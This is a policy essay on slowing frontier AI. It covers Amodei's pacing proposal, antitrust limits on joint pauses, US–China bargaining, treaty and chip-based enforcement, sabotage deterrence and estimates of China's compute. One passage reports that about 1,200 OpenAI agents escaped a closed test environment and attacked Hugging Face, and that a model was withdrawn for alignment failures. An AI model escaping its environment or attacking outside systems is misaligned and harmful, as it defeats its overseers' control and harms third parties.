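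Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei's essay and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk replied "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman's only firm promise was to admit evaluators, which a company can do without slowing down.

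Anthropic stands to gain from parts of the plan, and it was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the leading companies may be sincere, but argues that they could also use the time to deal with "overhangs" created by the rapid advance of their models. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes a harsher charge, close to Sacks's suspicion, that heavy regulation would shut out new companies because only large, established ones can afford to comply.

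The same article questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives an evaluator an obvious reason to please its client, which is an argument for having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

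A reply on X from Anthropic's side, preserved by The Code/X Archive, says the company tries to design rules that burden the leaders and spare smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would likewise restrain only the very best models and leave everyone else free to catch up, which would hurt Anthropic's business.

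This answer is fair for American newcomers, but it does not cover the Chinese competitors that the measures on chips and distillation are meant to hold back. Those competitors' cheaper models threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic would profit from the measures even if nobody used the larger lead to slow down.

### What the companies have done alone

The 2026 pauses give some idea of how far companies will slow down without an agreement. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and stopped work on its next model, Astra.

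OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its pause in training models for release lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra to selected customers a few days later. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers had told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

In September, OpenAI stopped again, pausing training of its latest models until it was confident it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also withdrew the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and later postponed training its next model.

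These decisions were expensive, but each company chose when to stop and when to restart, and OpenAI acted after its own systems had misbehaved. The stoppages whose lengths are known lasted weeks. Working at half speed for 14 months would set each company back seven months, and no company has offered to do that alone.

### Why a joint slowdown is hard to arrange

American companies that want to slow down together first have to consider the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. It forbids agreements in restraint of trade, which courts interpret to mean only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output with no other purpose, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts do not examine their actual effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

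Holland & Knight thinks the outcome would depend on which legal test the court applied. A court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and if it found that the agreement had no other purpose, even a strong safety argument would probably fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price, though the society argued that such competition would lead to unsafe work.

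Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent even a pause that the companies could verify. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also lists restrictions on output among the antitrust concerns that coordination raises. A court would look more favorably on companies that fund safety research together and set their development schedules separately. But that form of cooperation, the safest legally, does the least to slow development, because each company can still go as fast as it likes.

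The government could remove much of the antitrust risk. An existing law on cooperative research gives partial protection, and Congress could pass a fuller exemption. A Lawfare article proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Amodei asks for government mediation or waivers. In September, the White House signed an accord with the leading technology companies that let them meet and agree on safety standards, according to thezvi. But the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't stop private parties from suing.

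Legislation would avoid the problem, because a company that slows down on Congress's orders has made no agreement with its rivals. It would also bind unwilling companies, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace AI. In his second essay, published in November, he names five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to thezvi, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the new law. He also supports three bills on chip controls: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

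A law would still depend on honest reporting. Thezvi supports the proposal but doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company determined to evade them. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate one for its own use. Amodei describes his text as an early outline, and no American statute yet limits how fast a company may improve its models.

Allied governments could supply some of what Washington lacks. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies that use supply chains and export controls against autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most allies have no frontier developer to slow down, so they can help more through their control of chip supplies and data centres.

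The European Union can also set conditions for access to its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It therefore covers Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe, which an American law on domestic developers would not. However, the Act does not limit how fast AI advances, so the EU would have to add such a limit.

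Recent American policy has made such cooperation harder. Chinese companies rent advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, and NDTV reports that Trump's trade war in 2025 alienated many of the governments whose help he would need to stop this. In October thezvi wrote that the White House was "actively cutting off" Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few government bodies that test frontier models.

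### How large a lead is enough?

Even a government willing to slow down would have to decide when its lead was large enough to do so. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that America should first get further ahead, through stricter export controls and measures against distillation, and would then be comfortable with pacing. None of them could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian reads current policy as implying that a larger lead is always better, in which case "get ahead first" could be used indefinitely as an argument against slowing down.

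Amodei asks for the largest possible lead, *L*, but gives no figure for how much of it America should keep in reserve. If America keeps a reserve of *R* months, it can slow down for only (*L* − *R*)/(*q* − *p*) months. With a lead of seven months (*L* = 7), America at half speed (*p* = 0.5) and China at full speed (*q* = 1), a reserve of three months allows a slowdown of eight months, and a reserve of six allows two. If Washington keeps raising *R* to match *L*, the slowdown never begins.

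Qian thinks *R* depends more on anxiety than on measurement. Chinese models have trailed American ones consistently over the past year, yet Americans keep hearing that China is catching up. People who say so point to China's engineers, electricity and data, and Qian answers each point. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

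These figures support Qian's narrower claim that such advantages would not let China overtake during a slowdown of limited length. They don't establish how much of its lead Washington should keep in reserve. Measurements of the lead are uncertain, and a government that believes a Chinese lead would be disastrous has good reason to leave a margin for error.

The size of that margin depends on how much a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, published the day after Amodei's first essay, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. He doubts that a slightly better model gives a country military domination, and thinks Amodei neglects manufacturing, energy and alliances. If he is right, America would lose less by falling briefly behind and could keep a smaller margin.

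Amodei partly answers Qian, because he is not waiting for a larger lead. Anthropic has already delayed a training run, and in his second essay he argues, according to thezvi's summary, that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions now. Thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says. Amodei therefore differs from the people Qian met in Washington, but they could still object that any particular slowdown is too long. A law could settle this in advance by setting the measured lead at which limits would tighten or relax.

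### Getting ahead by going faster

The United States can widen its lead by slowing China or by speeding itself up. Qian notes that some ideas for getting ahead include recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to restrain. In its *2028* paper, Anthropic expected a compute advantage to become a lasting lead, partly because AI models will help build their successors. But four months later, Amodei wrote that developers must pursue that process very carefully, if at all.

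Speeding up before slowing down would not increase the total delay. Suppose that America, seven months ahead, doubles its speed for six months while China keeps its normal pace. The lead grows to 13 months. If America then drops to half speed, China needs another 26 months to catch up, instead of the 14 it would have needed without the sprint. But when China catches up, the frontier is still only seven months behind its original schedule, as it would have been if America had only slowed down. For the first 18 months the frontier is ahead of that schedule, so safety researchers face each new capability sooner. Slowing China does add to the total delay, as the table showed.

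A defender of the sprint could answer that a month of delay is worth more later, when the models are closer to the dangerous ones and researchers can learn more from them. Amodei's own remark about experimenting on bacteria supports this. But this is a gamble, because developers would have to stop sprinting before they reached the capabilities they fear, and nobody knows exactly at what point those will emerge.

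AI progress in America may already have sped up. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. If the estimate is right and Chinese developers have had no similar boost, Anthropic could halve its present speed without losing any of its lead over them. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* say the estimate isn't rigorous enough, and some attribute the company's progress to its fast-growing spending on compute. The estimate covers only one company, and Chinese developers can also use AI in their own research.

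## The view that only limits binding China too can slow the frontier

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's plan would gain far too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), published the day after Amodei's second essay, he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would probably have to slow down too.

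ChinaTalk, by contrast, concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own and keep its lead. Both views may be right, because a lead of a year or two helps little if alignment takes ten. Lifland's "many years" is a judgement, since nobody has measured how long alignment will take.

He wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious. He then wants Washington to try very hard to reach a deal. If talks fail and China seems determined to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), he would let the companies resume, but as slowly as they can without losing.

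*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, describes an easily enforced pause that would make companies spend all their compute on running models for outside customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

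### A bargain that doesn't fix China in second place

After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model, Goldstein and Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (March 2025) that collaboration was the rational American response. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Goldstein add that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

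Beijing might refuse an equal slowdown because it would preserve America's lead. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries drop to half speed. China would then need 14 months to reach America's current level, and the gap in capability would stay the same. If China kept its normal speed while America dropped to half speed, China would catch up in 14 months.

Throttling is meant to make staying out less attractive to China. The obvious tools are the tighter limits on chips, remote access and distillation that Amodei already wants. If America stayed at half speed, China would still gain by refusing to join unless these limits slowed it to below half speed too, and slowing it that much would be hard.

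The threat is stronger if America would also return to full speed. If China were held to 80 per cent of that speed, America's lead would grow from seven months to about 12 in two years. But America would be threatening to take the risk it wants to avoid. China would also make more progress outside the deal than inside it, about 19 months' worth in two years rather than 12. The threat therefore works only if Beijing cares more about its rank, or about the danger, than about what its own AI can do.

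China can also retaliate, and it did so effectively enough in the 2025 trade war that Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. A supporter of throttling could point out that Washington tightened its chip rules again in November 2026, days before Trump met Xi, and the meeting still went ahead. But GZERO Media describes the new rule as designed not to antagonise China too much, and a throttle strong enough to force a deal would be a harder test of China's restraint.

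If China refuses to stay second for good, a deal also has to let it gain ground, perhaps by letting it slow down less. For example, if America moved at half speed and China at 70 per cent, China would catch up after 35 months, by which time America would have been delayed by 17.5 months. Bessent would presumably find such a deal intolerable.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for AI. That treaty recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. China might accept an AI version that recognised it as one of the powers, but is unlikely to accept one that recognised only America.

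Beijing would also need a reason to believe that America would keep its side of a deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow, in which America would put a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If America broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But this guarantee would be weakest when America had most to gain from cheating. The paper considers it a serious difficulty that a stake that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that has acquired powerful AI, and that such a country might be able to steal it back.

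### A ceiling on training

Campaigners who want a full halt usually want China to halt as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks mainly for a treaty that China would also sign. PauseAI expects China to want such a treaty too if its enforcement is strong enough.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted such an agreement, known as Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances but leave today's safe applications in use. The agreement would set limits on the size of training runs, measured in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations), and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The parties would enforce the training limits by tracking chips and checking how they are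 used.

If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, a fleet of 100,000 performs about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in five months. The fleet would reach a treaty ceiling of 10²⁴ operations (a figure picked for the example) in about seven hours.

A ceiling that low is hard to enforce, because 80 hidden chips could exceed it in a year. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one published analysis shows that outsiders can detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Such a facility would exceed the example's ceiling in three days. Smaller sites may be detectable too, but spotting large buildings isn't enough to enforce a low ceiling. Enforcement also requires tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards.

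*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments may also have to limit algorithmic progress, because better methods can produce a more capable model from each permitted training run. Inspectors would find algorithmic research much harder to monitor than the number of chips, since a researcher can memorize a good idea and use it elsewhere.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows more development and starts later. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, trains models only in audited clusters and makes its research transparent. The paper argues that such mutual restraint works only if each country can act in time when the other secretly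 advances.

Most drafts are weakest on what "act" would mean. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what should happen after a violation is discovered, and what response would deter one. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a partial answer, which is that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. That is plausible when they sign, but less so several years later if nothing terrible has happened and other people are in office.

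An alternative is to plan for withdrawal when designing the treaty. *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* bases its design on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time is how long a party that withdraws would need to build what the deal forbade, and the limits are set to keep it long enough for the others to respond. The Iran deal collapsed, but for reasons the article describes as largely unrelated to this design. Beijing may draw a less comforting lesson, since the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

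*The Closing Window* also gives a reason to act soon. The United States and China are now the main AI developers and the main powers, and each could bring its allies into an agreement. If AI development spreads to more countries, or countries align less clearly with one of the two, a treaty will need more signatures.

### Chips that can run a model but not train one

A "hardwired pause" would lengthen breakout time by changing the chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday describe the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. It comes from a working paper that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run approved models efficiently but are useless in practice for training new ones. One design etches an approved model's weights into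 the circuits. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones came into use.

Businesses could therefore keep using AI, and demand for chips would continue. Chips built for a single model already exist, but they sell poorly because a better model soon makes them obsolete, a drawback that a pause would remove.

The plan relies on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. A country that left the agreement could not buy new training chips from the usual suppliers and would have to make its own. Rebuilding the whole chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Existing chips are the more immediate problem, because a country that left could use them to resume training until their owners retired them.

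The researchers write in Mint that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how fast training becomes more efficient, but that it might fail sooner if governments lost patience or didn't find enough of the existing chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Anyone cheating would have to hide a training run on that scale just to match today's frontier. He expects most owners to declare their chips, because chips leave a long paper trail and businesses that don't report them lose large tax savings.

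As algorithms become more efficient, a cheat needs fewer hidden chips to repeat a given training run. If an Astra-sized run needs *N* chips today and a cheat has hidden *H*, the cheat can repeat the run in the same time after log₂(*N*/*H*) doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If the run needs 100,000 chips and the cheat has hidden 1,000, that is 6.6 doublings, which would take nearly seven years if efficiency doubles every year, or 13 if it doubles every two. With 10,000 hidden chips, it is 3.3 doublings. Methods might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers test new ones by training models, but nobody has tried such a pause.

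Some earlier proposals would restrict the connections between chips to stop owners combining them into large training clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips with these restrictions do not yet exist and that developers are learning to do without fast connections. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Inference-only chips avoid this weakness because the chips themselves cannot train models. The old chips still can, and a cheater could spread them across many small sites.

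Eichengreen and his co-authors think the two governments could resist cheating because they are playing a repeated game, in which a breach today means losing cooperation later. Suppose each side gets 3 a year if both show restraint, 5 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Each government values next year's payoff at a fraction *δ* of this year's and discovers cheating after *k* years, after which both race permanently. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3/(1 − *δ*), and cheating is worth (5 − 4*δ*ᵏ)/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is at least as good as cheating if *δ*ᵏ is at least one half. If discovery takes one year, a government will comply if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If discovery takes five years, *δ* must be at least about 0.87.

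This is why impatient politicians and slow detection are dangerous together. The calculation also assumes that a country that cheats can be punished later. If a few years of secret training gave one country a decisive advantage, as Bessent fears, the threat of losing cooperation would not deter it.

The plan also does not say how to bring in an unwilling superpower. The researchers study only a case in which both governments want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing. Fithian says outsiders could slow down a country that refused, but forcing it to pause would be much harder. Holliday thinks a temporary American pause might interest China in joining, and Lifland hopes so too.

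### The threat of sabotage

The least cooperative proposal requires no signed agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that the rival is close to dominating the world through AI. If both sides can do this, neither can expect to finish first without interference. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

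The threat of sabotage is less likely to deter a state that hopes to gain more. Let *G* be the value of a project that succeeds, *C* the loss if a rival wrecks it, and *d* the chance that the rival finds and wrecks it in time. The project's expected value is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dC*, so the threat deters only if *d* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *C*). If the gain is nine times the loss, the saboteur must succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. A government that thinks the winner takes everything will therefore be very hard to deter.

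Such a high success rate looks difficult to achieve. Training is hard to recognise from outside, and recursive self-improvement may leave little time between a warning and a finished system. The two governments would also have to roughly agree on what justifies an attack, or one might attack ordinary commercial training.

A strike could also start a war. *The Closing Window* accepts that enforcement might in extreme cases require military force, but says that direct conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible. Fighting could also push both sides to develop AI faster. A defender of the strategy can reply that sabotage could take the form of a cyberattack that corrupts a training run, which may destroy months of work without killing anybody. Using cyberattacks would lower the risk of escalation, but it would also lower *C* and so weaken deterrence.

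### Asking for the tools first

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asks Washington only to help develop the tools for a later slowdown, a smaller request than any of these plans makes. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but neither began a formal pause in response, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The think tank also warned that important groups might ignore pacing until Washington or Beijing treated it as a priority, or at least a possibility.

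AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that there is no need to wait for new tools. With enough political will, it says, American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages and work logs. On this view, asking for tools first gives politicians a reason to delay.

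But full access would expose valuable company secrets. A Chinese inspector who read OpenAI's work logs would learn more about its methods than anyone could by distilling its models. The companies already keep some such secrets even from friendly American evaluators. Tools that could confirm compliance without exposing methods would make it easier for the companies to accept inspections, so the employees' request makes sense even if inspectors could start tomorrow.

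| | What it limits | Who must agree | What enforces it | If one party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Throttling for a deal** | The pace of AI development in both countries | Washington and Beijing | The American threat to throttle China | Washington can throttle again, and Beijing can retaliate |
| **Hardwired pause** | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Both governments, and in practice the chip-making countries | Control of the supply chain, and a census of old chips | It keeps any old chips it still has, but can't easily get new ones |
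| **MIRI's draft treaty** | Size of training runs, and dangerous research | A coalition led by both countries | Chip tracking and checks on use | The others must respond before it can catch up or pull ahead |
| **Sabotage** | Bids for dominance through AI | Nobody | Fear of attack | There is nothing to leave, but either side may strike |
| **Employees' letter** | Nothing yet | Washington, to support the work | Nothing yet | The tools remain available for a later deal |

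### Do chip controls bring China to the table or keep it away?

All the plans that need China's agreement depend on the chip controls already in force. In May 2026 Mark Beall argued in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that Trump was in a strong position to negotiate. Goldstein and Salib's threat also relies on America being able to make refusal harmful to China. Without the controls, China could keep racing with little extra difficulty.

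Critics think the same controls make Beijing doubt that any American proposal is about safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI through its hardware, and to the gradual decision to make China its main target. A treaty that begins by counting chips could look to Beijing like more of the same policy.

Some Chinese commentators already see the American slowdown debate in these terms. In Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), another reprint from the Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will really slow down, because each wants only the others to do so. Such articles show what Chinese state media will print and are weaker evidence of what Xi would sign. But Beall got a similar response in private when he told a counterpart in Beijing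 that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The controls have at least not stopped the two governments from talking. They agreed on an AI dialogue in September while the controls were in force, and Trump and Xi met in November within days of the new rule. Neither meeting produced a limit on Chinese training, so the controls may bring Beijing into talks without getting it to accept limits.

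Export controls give Washington leverage only if Beijing wants what Washington can offer, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in January 2026, but Beijing restricted purchases to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). But buyers in China also smuggle American chips, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that foreign cloud services supplied two fifths of China's AI compute before the November rule. Chinese AI companies want the chips, but their government, which would do the negotiating, also wants to stop depending on them.

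Beijing must also believe that it can't get relief from export controls by conceding less. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Trump had first asked for 20 per cent. Chinese negotiators have seen Washington sell access for money, so they have little reason to accept limits on their best models in exchange for it.

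Finally, the president has to be free to lift the controls, but GZERO Media expects Congress to add more of them to its annual defence bill. Beijing can't talk Trump out of controls written into law, which makes them a more credible threat but a worse bargaining chip. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between trading the controls with China and enforcing them robustly, but considers a middle path more likely. That path could be the worst of the three for anyone who wants a pacing deal, since half-enforced controls would give Beijing a grievance without slowing it much.

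Apparently Washington has never publicly offered to relax the chip controls in return for limits on Chinese training, so neither side of this dispute can cite a case where it was tried. The form of the offer would matter, because China would keep any chips it had bought if it later broke the deal, while the operator of an American-controlled data centre could cut off access to rented chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes chips that need a continuing licence signal, which the issuer could withhold. Either renting chips or licensing them this way would let Washington relax the controls gradually, as long as China kept to its limits.

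## How much AI compute each side has and can get

All of these plans depend on how many chips China has and how many more it can get, and nobody outside China knows either number precisely. The best-known comparison is a Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), which put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at 74 per cent, China's at 14 per cent and the European Union's at 4.8 per cent.

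Those shares come from Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers up to July 2025, which cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Haag calls the Chinese data unreliable and says that, because of smuggling, China may have more capacity than the data show. Still, the AI Futures Project estimated a similar split for 2024, with the United States holding about 75 per cent of advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. On either estimate, the United States has about five times as much compute as China.

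### Countries and laboratories

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Lin Junyang, while technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage at between ten and a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

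A national share includes idle chips and chips owned by universities, public bodies and small companies, while the laboratory ratio covers only what leading developers can use. If America has 5.3 times China's compute (74 divided by 14) and its laboratories have 16 times as much as China's, the American laboratories' share of their country's compute must be about three times the Chinese laboratories' share of theirs. Some of the difference between the two ratios may also come from timing, since the national figures stop in mid-2025. According to the AI Futures Project's 2025 figures, Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent.

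The two measures are easy to confuse. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts America's compute at 16 times China's. If America still has 74 per cent of the world's compute, that ratio would give China less than 5 per cent, well below other estimates.

Beijing could also narrow the compute gap between leading laboratories without new chips, by moving chips from many owners into one project. The AI Futures Project imagined a national effort with 10 per cent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company. Such a project would need two thirds of China's compute, including chips that now serve paying customers.

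### Counting China's chips

To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100 equivalents, usually by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this unit in April 2026 to count China's supply by source:

| Source | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese-designed chips** | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
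| **Legal imports** | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| **Smuggled chips** | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| **Chips rented abroad** | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| **Total** | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute China would need to train and run its models, came to nearly the same total, about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI then counted worldwide.

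Estimates from the autumn are higher. The Institute for Progress puts China's total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report from October. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million, a fifth of China's total, which implies a total of around 6 million. Some of the increase since April is real growth, and some comes from changes in the estimation models. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, so China's share of the world total has probably not risen.

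As a rough check on the Institute for Progress's total, 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports a Chinese figure of 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power in the country at the end of September 2026 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that an official total from 2025 was based on 16-bit operations. If the new figure is too, it is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ such operations a second. The Institute for Progress's total is equivalent to 3.6 million H100s without the rented chips. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them, which might explain part of the difference.

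### Chips from Chinese factories

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch puts the share at 6 per cent at most. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, estimates a lower share, 1 to 2 per cent of American production.

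Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch's breakdown of the 2026 chips shows how little of it Chinese factories supply:

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Ascend 950PR** | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| **Ascend 910C** | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles or smugglers |
| **Ascend 950DT** | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| **Ascend 950DT** | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

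Only 16 per cent of the chips have Chinese HBM. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM.

Analysts disagree about whether processors are also scarce. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to Congress in April, called advanced fabrication China's main near-term bottleneck. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, cannot buy machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, so it must print the finest patterns in several passes on older equipment. This lowers the yield (the share of chips that work) and raises the cost per chip.

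Yield also falls quickly as chips get larger. If fatal defects occur at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of chips of area *A* that work is e^(−*DA*). At an illustrative rate of one defect per five square centimetres, 26 per cent of chips would work at an area of 6.65 square centimetres and 45 per cent at 4, roughly the sizes of the processors in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 flagship chips. Epoch thinks Huawei probably made the 2026 processors smaller to improve yield, because it now has to rely much more on SMIC. Many of the earlier processors reportedly came from TSMC.

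SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, thinks SMIC could make enough processors. It says SMIC could produce tens of millions a year if it used all its capacity for Huawei's AI processors. Huawei will get fewer than that because SMIC has other customers, and the processors are useless without memory. Epoch's explanation seems better for 2026, since Huawei has designed a chip around inferior memory.

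Other Chinese companies besides Huawei also supply AI chips. Chinese-designed chips took 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. But unit counts overstate how much compute the smaller designers supply. Alibaba had sold about 470,000 of its own chips by April, which ChinaTalk counts as only 70,500 H100 equivalents.

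### Legal imports

Measuring compute in H100 equivalents also understates China's ability to serve users. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, before sales stopped in April 2025. ChinaTalk counts them as only 224,000 H100 equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its high memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than the H100 at running finished models.

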